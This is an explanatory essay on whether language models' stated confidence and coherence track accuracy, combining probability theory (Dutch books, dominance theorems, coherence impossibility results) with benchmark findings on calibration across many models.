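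If the same samples determine both which group of answers is largest and what share it holds, the estimated share is too high on average, because luck helped put that group in front. Measuring the share on fresh samples removes this error, but the estimate is then too low whenever the wrong group was largest in the first batch. When the two leading groups are nearly tied, both errors shrink only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving them takes four times as many samples. The method also works only when separate answers can have the same meaning. Ten replies naming a capital city fall into two or three groups, but ten two-page reports on the same subject will usually form ten groups.

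## What theory says about coherence, accuracy and truth

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC all require someone to mark the answers right or wrong. A test of relational coherence doesn't, so if incoherence reliably accompanied wrong answers, it could warn of them without that work. Mathematicians and philosophers studied the connection between coherence and truth long before language models existed. They proved that incoherence guarantees some error, though a coherent system can still be inaccurate.

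### Bets that lose whatever happens

The oldest argument for coherence treats a probability as a price. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.6 should regard $0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. If they also give the negation 0.6, they should regard $0.60 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is false. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out exactly $1, because only one ticket can win. If the two probabilities summed to 0.8, the bookmaker would instead buy both tickets for $0.80 and collect $1.

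Bruno de Finetti's theorem generalises the example: a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that it obeys the axioms of probability, exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. The axioms require that no probability is negative, that a certain truth gets 1, and that the probability that one or the other of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows, for each axiom, how to construct a set of bets that guarantees a loss for anyone who violates it. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss.

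The loss may never happen, because a person can refuse to bet. The same prices also guarantee a gain to anyone who can sell both tickets at $0.60. The theorem is better read as showing that incoherent prices put inconsistent values on the same thing, which is a fault even if no one bets.

Coherence is also a stricter standard than it looks, because it requires giving every mathematical truth probability 1. Someone who has never looked up the millionth digit of π might sensibly give a 10% probability that it is 7. That is incoherent, because the digit is fixed by mathematics and the probability must be either 0 or 1. Full coherence on purely mathematical questions would therefore mean getting every answer right, and nobody could test for it without knowing the answers. Practical tests check only a few simple relations, such as the one between a claim and its negation, and a model can pass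 those while violating many others.

### The dominance theorem

A second argument for coherence is based on accuracy instead of money. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that receives a lower penalty for inaccuracy whatever happens. They also proved that no forecast beats a coherent one in every outcome. Both results hold for every continuous proper scoring rule, including squared error.

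A forecast of 60% for an event and 60% for its negation has a summed squared error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever comes true. A forecast of 50% for each always has an error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Predd and colleagues use an example with two events, the first of which can't happen without the second. A forecast of 95% for the first and 55% for the second has an error of 0.205 if both happen, 1.105 if only the second does, and 1.205 if neither does. A forecast of 60% and 90% has a lower error in all three cases, at 0.17, 0.37 and 1.17.

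The proof is geometric. The two probabilities in a forecast are the coordinates of a point, and the possible outcomes for an event and its negation are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). De Finetti showed that the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the outcome points, which here form the straight line between them. The forecast (0.6, 0.6) lies off that line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5), which is closer to both outcomes. Since the penalty is the squared distance from the outcome, moving the forecast there lowers the penalty by at least the square of the distance moved, here 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The same argument works for other proper scoring rules, with a different notion of distance.

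The scoring rule must be proper. With absolute errors instead of squared ones, 60/60 and 50/50 both have a total error of 1.0 whatever happens, so coherence gives no advantage.

Joyce gives a philosophical argument for coherence in *Accuracy and Coherence*. Joyce holds that accuracy is worth having for its own sake, and that for any incoherent set of degrees of belief, some coherent alternative would be more accurate in every possible world. Incoherent beliefs are therefore irrational, and the argument doesn't rely on betting to show this. The essay also corrects Joyce's 1998 argument, which placed conditions on measures of accuracy that were stronger than necessary and not all well justified.

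The current revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) states a stronger theorem from 2022, which drops the assumption that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for individual claims. It also reports Ben Levinstein's objection that if the importance of a question depends on how things turn out, and the penalties reflect this, the scoring rule is no longer proper and the argument fails.

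Different scoring rules also lead to different repairs of an incoherent forecast. Suppose a model gives 99% to a claim and 50% to its negation. Under squared error, the nearest coherent forecast gives the claim 74.5%. Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, it gives the claim 90.9%. If the claim is false, the logarithmic repair has a total squared error of 1.65, against 1.23 for the original. The theorem shows that the pair of numbers is flawed, but not which numbers the model should have given.

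### Coherent forecasters who are wrong

Coherent forecasters are not necessarily more accurate than incoherent ones. The table gives the summed squared error for four forecasts of a claim and its negation.

| Claim / negation | Sum | Penalty if the claim is true | Penalty if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% / 1% | 1.0 | 0.0002 | 1.96 |
| 50% / 50% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% / 60% | 1.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
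| 90% / 30% | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.30 |

If the claim is false, the coherent 99/1 forecaster has nearly four times the squared error of the incoherent 60/60 forecaster. If the claim is true, the incoherent 90/30 forecaster has a much lower error than the coherent 50/50 forecaster. The dominance theorem compares each incoherent forecast with its own coherent correction. For 90/30, the correction under squared error is 80/20, which would lower the error by 0.02 whether the claim is true or false.

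A little algebra shows how small a part of the total this is. Write p for the probability of the claim and q for that of its negation. Let d = p + q − 1 be the gap, and let m = (p + 1 − q) / 2 be the repaired probability of the claim. Then

penalty = 2(m − outcome)² + d²/2

where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The second term is the whole cost of incoherence, and a negation test measures nothing else. The first depends on whether the model leans toward the right answer, and how strongly. It can be anything from 0 to 2, whereas a gap of 0.2 costs 0.02. The average gaps that Li and colleagues measured imply average costs of at least 0.002 per pair for Jev and 0.043 for Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities, when simply answering 50/50 costs 0.50.

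Software can also easily make a model's probabilities coherent. It can take the model's probability p for a claim and report 1 − p for the negation, or rescale the probabilities of the letters A to D to sum to 1, as evaluators commonly do for multiple-choice questions. This removes incoherence as a warning sign, although the model itself has not improved. Some repairs also make a forecast less accurate. If a model gives a claim 90% and its negation 30%, dividing both by their sum gives 75% and 25%. If the claim is true, this raises the total squared error from 0.10 to 0.125.

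When someone compares different methods of judging, better accuracy can even go with worse coherence. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, illustrates this with a person guessing which of two cities is larger. The person goes through a list of clues, such as whether each city has an airport, with the most telling clue first. The simplest rule is to stop at the first clue that favours one of the cities. A more careful rule is to continue until one city is two clues ahead, so that a single misleading clue can't settle the matter. Here are three cities and how they score on five clues:

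| | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clue 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Clues 3, 4 and 5 (each) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The careful rule ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible for sizes. The simple rule never produces such a circle. Thorstad doesn't measure the careful rule's accuracy, but points out that as the required lead grows, the rule approaches a plain count of clues, which in many settings predicts about as well as linear regression. Thorstad claims only that accuracy and coherence often diverge in this way for reasoners with limited resources. This makes ranking models by coherence a doubtful substitute for ranking them by accuracy.

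Even comparing one reasoner with itself at different times is not straightforward. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2022) argues that when an incoherent person revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard method of learning from evidence, the new beliefs can be less coherent than the old ones. How coherent the person ends up therefore depends partly on luck. The theory has a separate requirement for beliefs that change over time, called the martingale property.

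### A floor under the error

Incoherence does prove that there is some error, and one can calculate a minimum. Let t be the correct probability of a claim, so that its negation has the correct probability 1 − t. The two errors, with their signs, add up to the gap:

(p − t) + (q − (1 − t)) = p + q − 1

The sizes of the two errors must therefore sum to at least the size of the gap. If p and q sum to 1.2, we can tell without knowing t that the errors sum to at least 0.2, so at least one of the two probabilities is off by 0.1 or more. If p and q sum to exactly 1, the minimum is zero, but the errors can still be as large as 0.99 each, with opposite signs, as they are for the 99/1 forecaster when the claim is false.

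The same reasoning works for longer lists. Suppose a model gives 30% to each of ten towns, exactly one of which is the capital. The probabilities sum to 3 instead of 1, so the errors total at least 2, an average of at least 0.2 per town. In general, the truth is a coherent set of probabilities, so a forecast is always at least as far from the truth as it is from the nearest coherent forecast.

For ordinary factual questions, where t is 0 or 1, the minimum is often far below the actual error. The errors of the 60/60 forecaster sum to 1.0, five times the guaranteed 0.2. The minimum is more informative when the right answer is a probability, as in the problems Potash set for frontier models. The two errors must then add up to at least the gap between a model's direct answer and the one calculated from its other answers. But the direct answer could be exactly right, with all the error in the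 calculated one, so the positive correlations Potash found within every model don't follow from arithmetic alone.

The minimum total error of an answer rises with its coherence gap, but the error can be large even when the gap is zero. A coherence test could therefore catch most of a model's mistakes or hardly any, depending on how many of them come with a gap, and no theorem determines that number.

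### When agreement among witnesses counts

Philosophers also use "coherence" for how well several claims support one another, which is different from obeying the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* introduces this sense with the example of witnesses who tell the same story. Of the scores for language models, sampling agreement comes closest to this kind of coherence. Ten runs that all answer "Canberra" resemble ten witnesses who agree, but whether the runs should be as convincing depends on what makes witnesses convincing.

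In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that even rather unreliable witnesses can jointly make a story highly probable. There are so many false stories that independent liars would hardly hit on the same one. Laurence BonJour went further in 1985 and held that the witnesses need no credibility at all to begin with, provided they are independent. Later work, beginning with a 1997 paper by Michael Huemer, showed that on the standard definitions BonJour was mistaken. Agreement needs both of these conditions:

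- Independence: once it is settled whether the claim is true, one witness's report makes no difference to the probability of another's.
- Individual credibility: a single report, taken alone, raises the probability of the claim.

Given independence, every report multiplies the odds of the claim by the same factor:

L = P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

Suppose a claim starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each witness is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false (L = 3). One report raises the probability to 25%, a second to 50% and a third to 75%. If L is 1, the reports are equally likely either way, and even a thousand of them leave the claim at 10%. Agreement therefore raises the probability only when each report is some evidence on its own. These figures also assume that the witnesses are independent. If the second and third only repeat what the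 first told them, the probability stays at 25%.

Huemer later rejected the standard definition of independence and showed that BonJour's position is at least consistent under other definitions. Ted Poston thinks the result is a product of the probabilistic framework and doesn't apply to theories in which claims cohere by explaining each other. But statistics and computer science use the standard definition, and the calculation is not in dispute in those fields.

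### Shogenji's measure and the impossibility results

To ask whether more coherent reports are more often true, one first needs a number for coherence. Tomoji Shogenji proposed the best-known one in 1999:

C(A₁, …, Aₙ) = P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) / (P(A₁) × … × P(Aₙ))

The coherence measure C divides the probability that all the claims are true by what that probability would be if the claims were unrelated, so unrelated claims have a C of 1. Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects. If two witnesses both name John, C = 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10. If one says "John or James" and the other says "John or Mary", C = 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 2.5. If one names John and the other names Mary, C = 0. C is higher when witnesses agree on something more specific, so if there were only two suspects and both witnesses named the same one, C would be only 2. A rival measure, the overlap between the claims, gives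 every case of full agreement the same value. Philosophers have not settled on one measure, and *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) added another.

A coherence measure is truth-conducive if a set of reports that scores higher on it is always more likely to be true, other things being equal. These other things include the credibility of the individual witnesses, who must also be independent. Two theorems show that no coherence measure is truth-conducive, even under these favourable conditions.

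Erik Olsson's 2005 proof needs only two witnesses who agree. In the following invented case, each witness either knows who committed the crime or names a suspect at random, and nobody can tell which.

| Suspects | Shogenji's measure | Chance that a given witness knows | Chance that the named suspect did it | Chance that both witnesses know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 60% | 2% |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 33% | 9% |
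| 2 | 2 | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 93% | 77% |

When the witnesses probably know nothing, the more coherent reports are less likely to be true than the less coherent ones (33% against 60%), but the order reverses when the witnesses are better. Olsson proved that for any measure of coherence, the witnesses' reliability can be chosen so that more coherent reports are less likely to be true, unless the measure gives every case of two agreeing witnesses the same value.

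Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, had already reached a similar conclusion with sets of three claims. Here is an invented pair of sets that behaves as their proof requires. In set S, all three claims are true with probability 10%, and otherwise exactly one is. In set T, all three are true with probability 10%, exactly two with probability 20%, and none with probability 70%. Let x be the probability that a witness makes a report if it is false, divided by the probability if it is true, so a low x means a good witness. Each false claim makes the three reports less likely by a factor of x, and the chance that all three claims are true, given the reports, is

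S: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9x²)

T: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2x + 0.7x³)

For x = 0.1 this gives 92% for S and 83% for T. For x = 0.5 it gives 31% for S and 35% for T. Shogenji's measure ranks T higher, 7.9 to 1.6, which is the wrong order when the witnesses are good, while a measure that ranked S higher would be wrong when they are poor. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that one can rank only some pairs of sets, but that this partial ranking is enough for a coherence theory.

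Perhaps coherence is evidence of the witnesses' reliability instead of the truth of their story. In the last column of the table, the chance that both witnesses know the culprit rises with Shogenji's measure at either level of reliability. Olsson and Stefan Schubert showed in 2007 that this holds in restricted scenarios, where they called the measure reliability-conducive. Schubert (2012), in *Is coherence conducive to reliability?*, proved that no coherence measure is reliability-conducive in general.

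Three witnesses are enough for Shogenji's measure of coherence to rise while the chance that the witnesses are reliable falls. Suppose each witness has a 50% chance of knowing the facts and otherwise guesses, and each makes a different claim that has a 10% chance of being true. A guesser makes the claim 10% of the time, whether or not it is true. In one case, all three claims are true together 1% of the time, and no two are ever true without the third. The measure is 10, and the chance that all three witnesses know the facts is 59%. In another case, all three claims are true together 1.1% of the time, and any given two are true together 3% of the time. The measure rises to 11, but the chance that all three witnesses know the facts falls to 46%, because it is now more likely that two knew the facts and the third guessed. The chance that any given witness knows the facts also falls, but only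 from 76% to 75%.

Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, set out several ways for defenders of coherence to escape the theorems about truth. One much-discussed route is to dispute what counts as "other things being equal". In the example with suspects, the accused's starting probability of guilt is 50% in one case and 10% in the other, so other things are not equal. This objection has some merit, but for two agreeing witnesses Shogenji's measure is 1 / P(A), so holding the starting probability fixed also fixes the measure. Olsson warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coherentism that with enough such conditions coherence becomes truth-conducive by definition. He is a party to the dispute, but the warning seems right.

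These theorems require a more coherent set to always be more probable, so a single counterexample is enough for a measure to fail. A measure with many counterexamples can still be a useful warning sign in practice. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, described in the same entry, the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one for almost every established measure. How often this happens depends on the cases simulated, so a figure for made-up witnesses doesn't carry over to a language model.

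### Repeated answers as witnesses

Repeated runs of one model are independent given the model and the question, because the software draws each answer afresh. But the condition requires independence given the truth, and the runs don't meet it. Suppose the question is the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and the first run answers Sydney. That is a sign that the model has learned this mistake, so the second run is more likely to answer Sydney too. All the runs share one training history, much as witnesses might all have read the same newspaper.

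Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally often correct. If its errors were independent from run to run, ten identical answers would be right with a probability of about 99.98%. If it always repeats its first answer, the nine extra runs add no information, and the ten identical answers are right 70% of the time.

Real models presumably fall in between. A model might, for example, have a fixed answer to half of all questions, right 80% of the time, and toss a coin on every run for the other half. A single answer from this model is right 65% of the time. When two runs agree, their answer is right 70% of the time, rising to 74% for three runs and almost exactly 80% for ten. Agreement is informative because it makes it less likely that the model is tossing a coin. But more runs can't raise accuracy above 80%, because the model repeats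 its fixed errors every time. Doing better requires a source that makes different mistakes, which a second model may not do if it learned from much of the same text.

Individual credibility can also fail for some subjects and not others. On questions that invite a popular misconception, a model might be right only 40% of the time. If its runs were independent, ten matching answers would be right less than 2% of the time, so more agreement would be a reason for less trust. A user who knows only the model's overall accuracy can't tell which questions are like this.

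Disagreement between runs shows that some answers are wrong even if neither condition holds. If seven runs produce Canberra and three produce Sydney, at least three of the ten are wrong, however much the runs have in common.

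## Benchmark results on stated confidence

Researchers have to measure whether a real model's stated confidence reflects how often it is wrong. The results depend heavily on how hard the questions are and which generation of models answered them.

### Hard and easy question sets

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, then tested 11 models released between 2024 and mid-2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88%, while 79% of the answers were right. These averages depend on the mix of questions. They fall to 80% and 73% when each set has equal weight, and the results vary much more from set to set. The table shows averages over the 11 models.

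| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96.2% | 91.0% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94.4% | 82.0% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 58.6% | 84.0% |
| LifeEval | Estimating age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 52.1% | 68.9% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, which was slightly overconfident even on the easy sets.

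The average accuracy of 58.6% on the logic puzzles is misleading because four models solved at least 95% of them and the other seven solved between 29% and 45%. Those seven still stated average confidences between 64% and 90%. GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 86% but solved 36% of the puzzles, while o3 stated 82% and solved 97%.

In HaluEval, the prompt presented each answer as the model's own earlier work and asked how likely it was to be correct. About half of the answers were deliberately false. Across all the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average likelihood of 96%, and o3 gave 54%, close to the share that was correct.

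### LifeEval

The six sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. For each of its 808 questions, the model receives an American's sex and an age the person has reached, and estimates the age at death. The model also gives the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

Official US life tables list, for each sex, the probability q_i that somebody who has reached age i dies at that age. For a person who has reached age a, the exact probability that an estimate k is within r years is

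p = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over the ages i from k − r to k + r

S_i = (1 − q_a) × (1 − q_(a+1)) × … × (1 − q_(i−1))

S_i is the chance of surviving from age a to age i. The formula lets the researchers compare each stated confidence with a known probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome. It also gives the best possible estimate for each question, and a model that always answered with that estimate would score 56.8% on average.

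For the 1-year range, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their average stated confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the questions got easier, but by less than the true probability did.

The study also fitted a line for each model relating overconfidence to difficulty. A slope near 0 means confidence falls about as fast as the questions get harder, and a slope near 1 means it hardly falls at all. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence stayed around 80% whether the question was easy or nearly impossible. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053.

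### How noise produces a hard-easy effect

The hard-easy effect is overconfidence on hard questions combined with underconfidence on easy ones. Psychologists described it in people in the 1970s. It can appear even when confidence scores are perfectly calibrated, so it does not necessarily reflect a flaw in judgment.

Suppose half the questions in a test are hard, with a 50% chance that a model answers correctly, and half are easy, with a 90% chance. The model classifies questions as hard or easy correctly only 75% of the time. Of the questions it classifies as easy, it gets 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% right, and of those it classifies as hard, 60%. If it states these two numbers as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated when the answers are grouped by stated confidence. But when they are grouped by actual difficulty, its average confidence on the hard questions is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25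 × 80% = 65%, which is 15 points too high, and on the easy ones it is 75%, which is 15 points too low.

Michael and colleagues think this kind of noise is the simplest explanation of the effect, and they accept that the overall overconfidence they found is partly due to the difficulty of their questions. A result such as "models are overconfident by nine points" therefore depends on the test as much as on the models, and a company with easier questions might find the same models underconfident.

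The stated confidence on LifeEval is harder to justify, because each question gives the age, sex and range that determine its difficulty. Rough knowledge of how long people live is enough to show that 34% is too high for a one-year range.

### Reasoning models and chat models

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. On LifeEval, the five models marketed as reasoning models scored almost the same as the six chat models (54.2% against 52.8%), because nearly every model's estimates were close to the best possible. The reasoning models were much better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. This correlation shows how well a model's confidence responded to difficulty visible in the question, which is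 an easier task than detecting its own mistakes.

Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from remembering the life tables, in which case the benchmark is partly testing recall rather than judgment. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check every reply for signs of the tables. It found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3. The two Claude reasoning models almost never showed clear use of the tables. On replies with no sign of the tables, they still had an advantage over the chat models, though Claude Sonnet 4's was small. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.037 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.071, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o, the best chat model.

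On the other question sets, the gap between the groups varies a lot. Average ECE was 0.06 for reasoning models and 0.07 for chat models on SciQ, 0.10 and 0.12 on BoolQ, and 0.19 and 0.40 on the logic puzzles, where accuracy also differed greatly. The two labels are also imprecise. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study labels a chat model, solved 97% of the logic puzzles, while the two Claude models labeled as reasoning models solved less than half. The chat group also contains several older and smaller models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

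GPT-5 allows a cleaner comparison because its users can set how much it reasons. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran it at three settings on Confidence Bench, their July 2026 test. Its Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. Scores from repeated runs had standard deviations between 0.006 and 0.016, so the improvement from low to standard may be real, but the difference between standard and high could easily be chance.

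### Confidence Bench

Confidence Bench has 200 unpublished questions with four answer options each. They are divided equally among spatial puzzles, exact calculations, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 the questions three times each. A volunteer also answered them, with internet access and one minute per question.

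Five of the 15 models did worse than the baseline of 0.1875, the expected Brier score for random guesses each stated with 25% confidence (0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²).

The last column of the table gives the fairer baseline a(1 − a), where a is the model's accuracy. A model can beat this baseline only if its scores separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, so the comparison partly makes up for the fact that the published results don't include AUROC.

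| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | a(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| GPT-5, standard setting | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
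| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview share the best Brier score. Gemini got more answers right, while Opus offset its extra errors with more informative confidence scores. ffrench-Constant and colleagues name Opus as the best calibrated model and conclude that accuracy and calibration are separate. The Brier scores alone don't establish this, because they are equal to three decimal places and any smaller difference is within the variation between runs. Smoothed expected calibration error (ECE) is better evidence, at 0.059 for Opus and 0.115 for Gemini. The volunteer beat a(1 − a), the Brier score for always stating a confidence equal to one's overall accuracy a, by more than any model did, but one person's result is weak evidence about people in general.

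Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the newest models in the test and had the worst score. Nearly all its stated probabilities were close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right. Stating 55% every time would have given it a much better score.

On the supposedly unknowable questions, strong models usually stated 25% confidence but were right far more often. Perhaps the wrong options were easier to rule out than their author intended. The prompt also defined 25 as a random guess, which may have encouraged the models to use that number whenever they lacked direct knowledge.

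### Forecasts of events after training

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on events. All the questions were settled in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised the answers. Answering "no" to every question would have been 60% accurate.

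| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Share wrong above 90% confidence | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% | 0.120 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% | 0.298 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high reasoning | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% | 0.395 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% | 0.284 |

The last column is probably wrong for every model except Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt asked for the probability that the outcome would be "yes", but GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions and stated a number below 50 only once. It was evidently reporting its confidence in its chosen answer. The ECE calculation therefore treated a "no" with 90% confidence as a 90% forecast of "yes". Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek did the same as GPT-5.2 on many questions. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "no" 191 times and stated a number below 50 on 177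 questions, so it largely followed the instruction.

The columns for average confidence and for errors above 90% are safer to rely on, because they count a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no". They still show overconfidence in all five models, ranging from about 4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 16 for Qwen. When a model was more than 90% confident, it was wrong 15% to 32% of the time.

Confidence also discriminated poorly between right and wrong answers. The published averages imply that it was only 2 to 7 points higher on right ones. The difficulty of the task explains some of this, since nobody can tell in advance which of two equally likely events will happen.

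Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, but the main evidence is one model's result, GPT-5.2's ECE of 0.395. Average confidence exceeds accuracy by 12 to 16 points for the three models Nel lists as using reasoning, and by 4 and 9 points for the other two. These gaps are consistent with Nel's conclusion, but the comparison covers only five models, each from a different company, and LifeEval's results suggest the opposite.

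### Frontier models in 2026

The longest-running public record of stated confidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions with short, checkable answers. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists each model's accuracy and usually its calibration error in percentage points. Like ECE, this error compares confidence with accuracy in bins, but it averages the squared gaps and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

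The last column gives 100 minus the model's accuracy, which is the calibration error it would have if it claimed 100% confidence on every question. The first two rows come from the leaderboard in early December 2026, and the rest from the leaderboard's figures of 1 May 2026, as reproduced in a copy of Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026).

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
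|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate entry, December | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second most accurate entry, December | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 92 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 96 |

More accurate models generally have lower calibration errors, largely because constant high confidence is less wrong when more answers are correct. The most accurate entry in December has half the calibration error of Nova Pro, but both have only moderately lower errors than they would if they claimed certainty every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is barely lower than it would be on that basis. The second entry in the table, with an error of 20, shows that much better calibration is possible at the same accuracy.

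In August 2025, the most accurate entry on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50. The lowest calibration error of any entry was 34. The best results have improved since then, but some new models have no published calibration error, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was 46.1% accurate.

The organisers' choice of questions exaggerates overconfidence. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models of the time had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. The effect should be weaker for later models, which the organisers didn't use to select questions.

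A model can also have a low calibration error on hard questions because it is cautious about everything. Scale AI checked for this in April 2025 with GSM8K, a set of easy mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 was right 96.7% of the time but stated an average confidence of 84%, whereas o4-mini was right 96.9% of the time and stated 99%. o3 was similarly cautious in Michael and colleagues' results on SciQ, with 98% accuracy and an average confidence of 83%.

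For the newest models, more evidence comes from tests that penalise wrong answers than from tests in which the model states a probability. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) consists of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining leaves the score unchanged, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

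When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). In later results, the share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, autumn 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

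Claude Fable 5.2's net score of 67 is the highest in the test, even though Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October, which lowered most models' scores. The improvement comes mainly from more correct answers, since Fable 5.2 declined to answer no more often than Fable 5.1. When it did not give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time.

Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, by contrast, gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they failed to get right, and declined or partly answered the rest. Versions of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, so the accuracy of these two Gemini models can't be above about 65%. A model can also get a low rate on this measure by declining almost every question, and a model with only 1.7 billion parameters has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The test measures how often a model holds back at one particular threshold.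 Models don't state probabilities in it, so it can't show whether Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence.

### From benchmarks to everyday questions

Most of these tests fix the format of the answer and the confidence score. A person who asks for advice seldom offers four options, and the reply may contain several claims of varying quality. Researchers also drop replies that don't fit the format. Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies in which a model said something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", although these may be among the model's most honest answers. They also kept only the questions that every model had answered in a readable form, which reduced the logic puzzles from 230 to 86.

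Memorisation is also a problem with public questions. A model trained on the SciQ answers can be right and confident without being able to judge its own knowledge. Unpublished questions and forecasts avoid this, but outsiders can't check unpublished questions, and forecasts involve a kind of uncertainty that most factual questions don't have.

Errors in the answer key distort results in the same way as grading errors. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) reports that FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's organisers partly replicated this finding and later began publishing a regularly corrected version.

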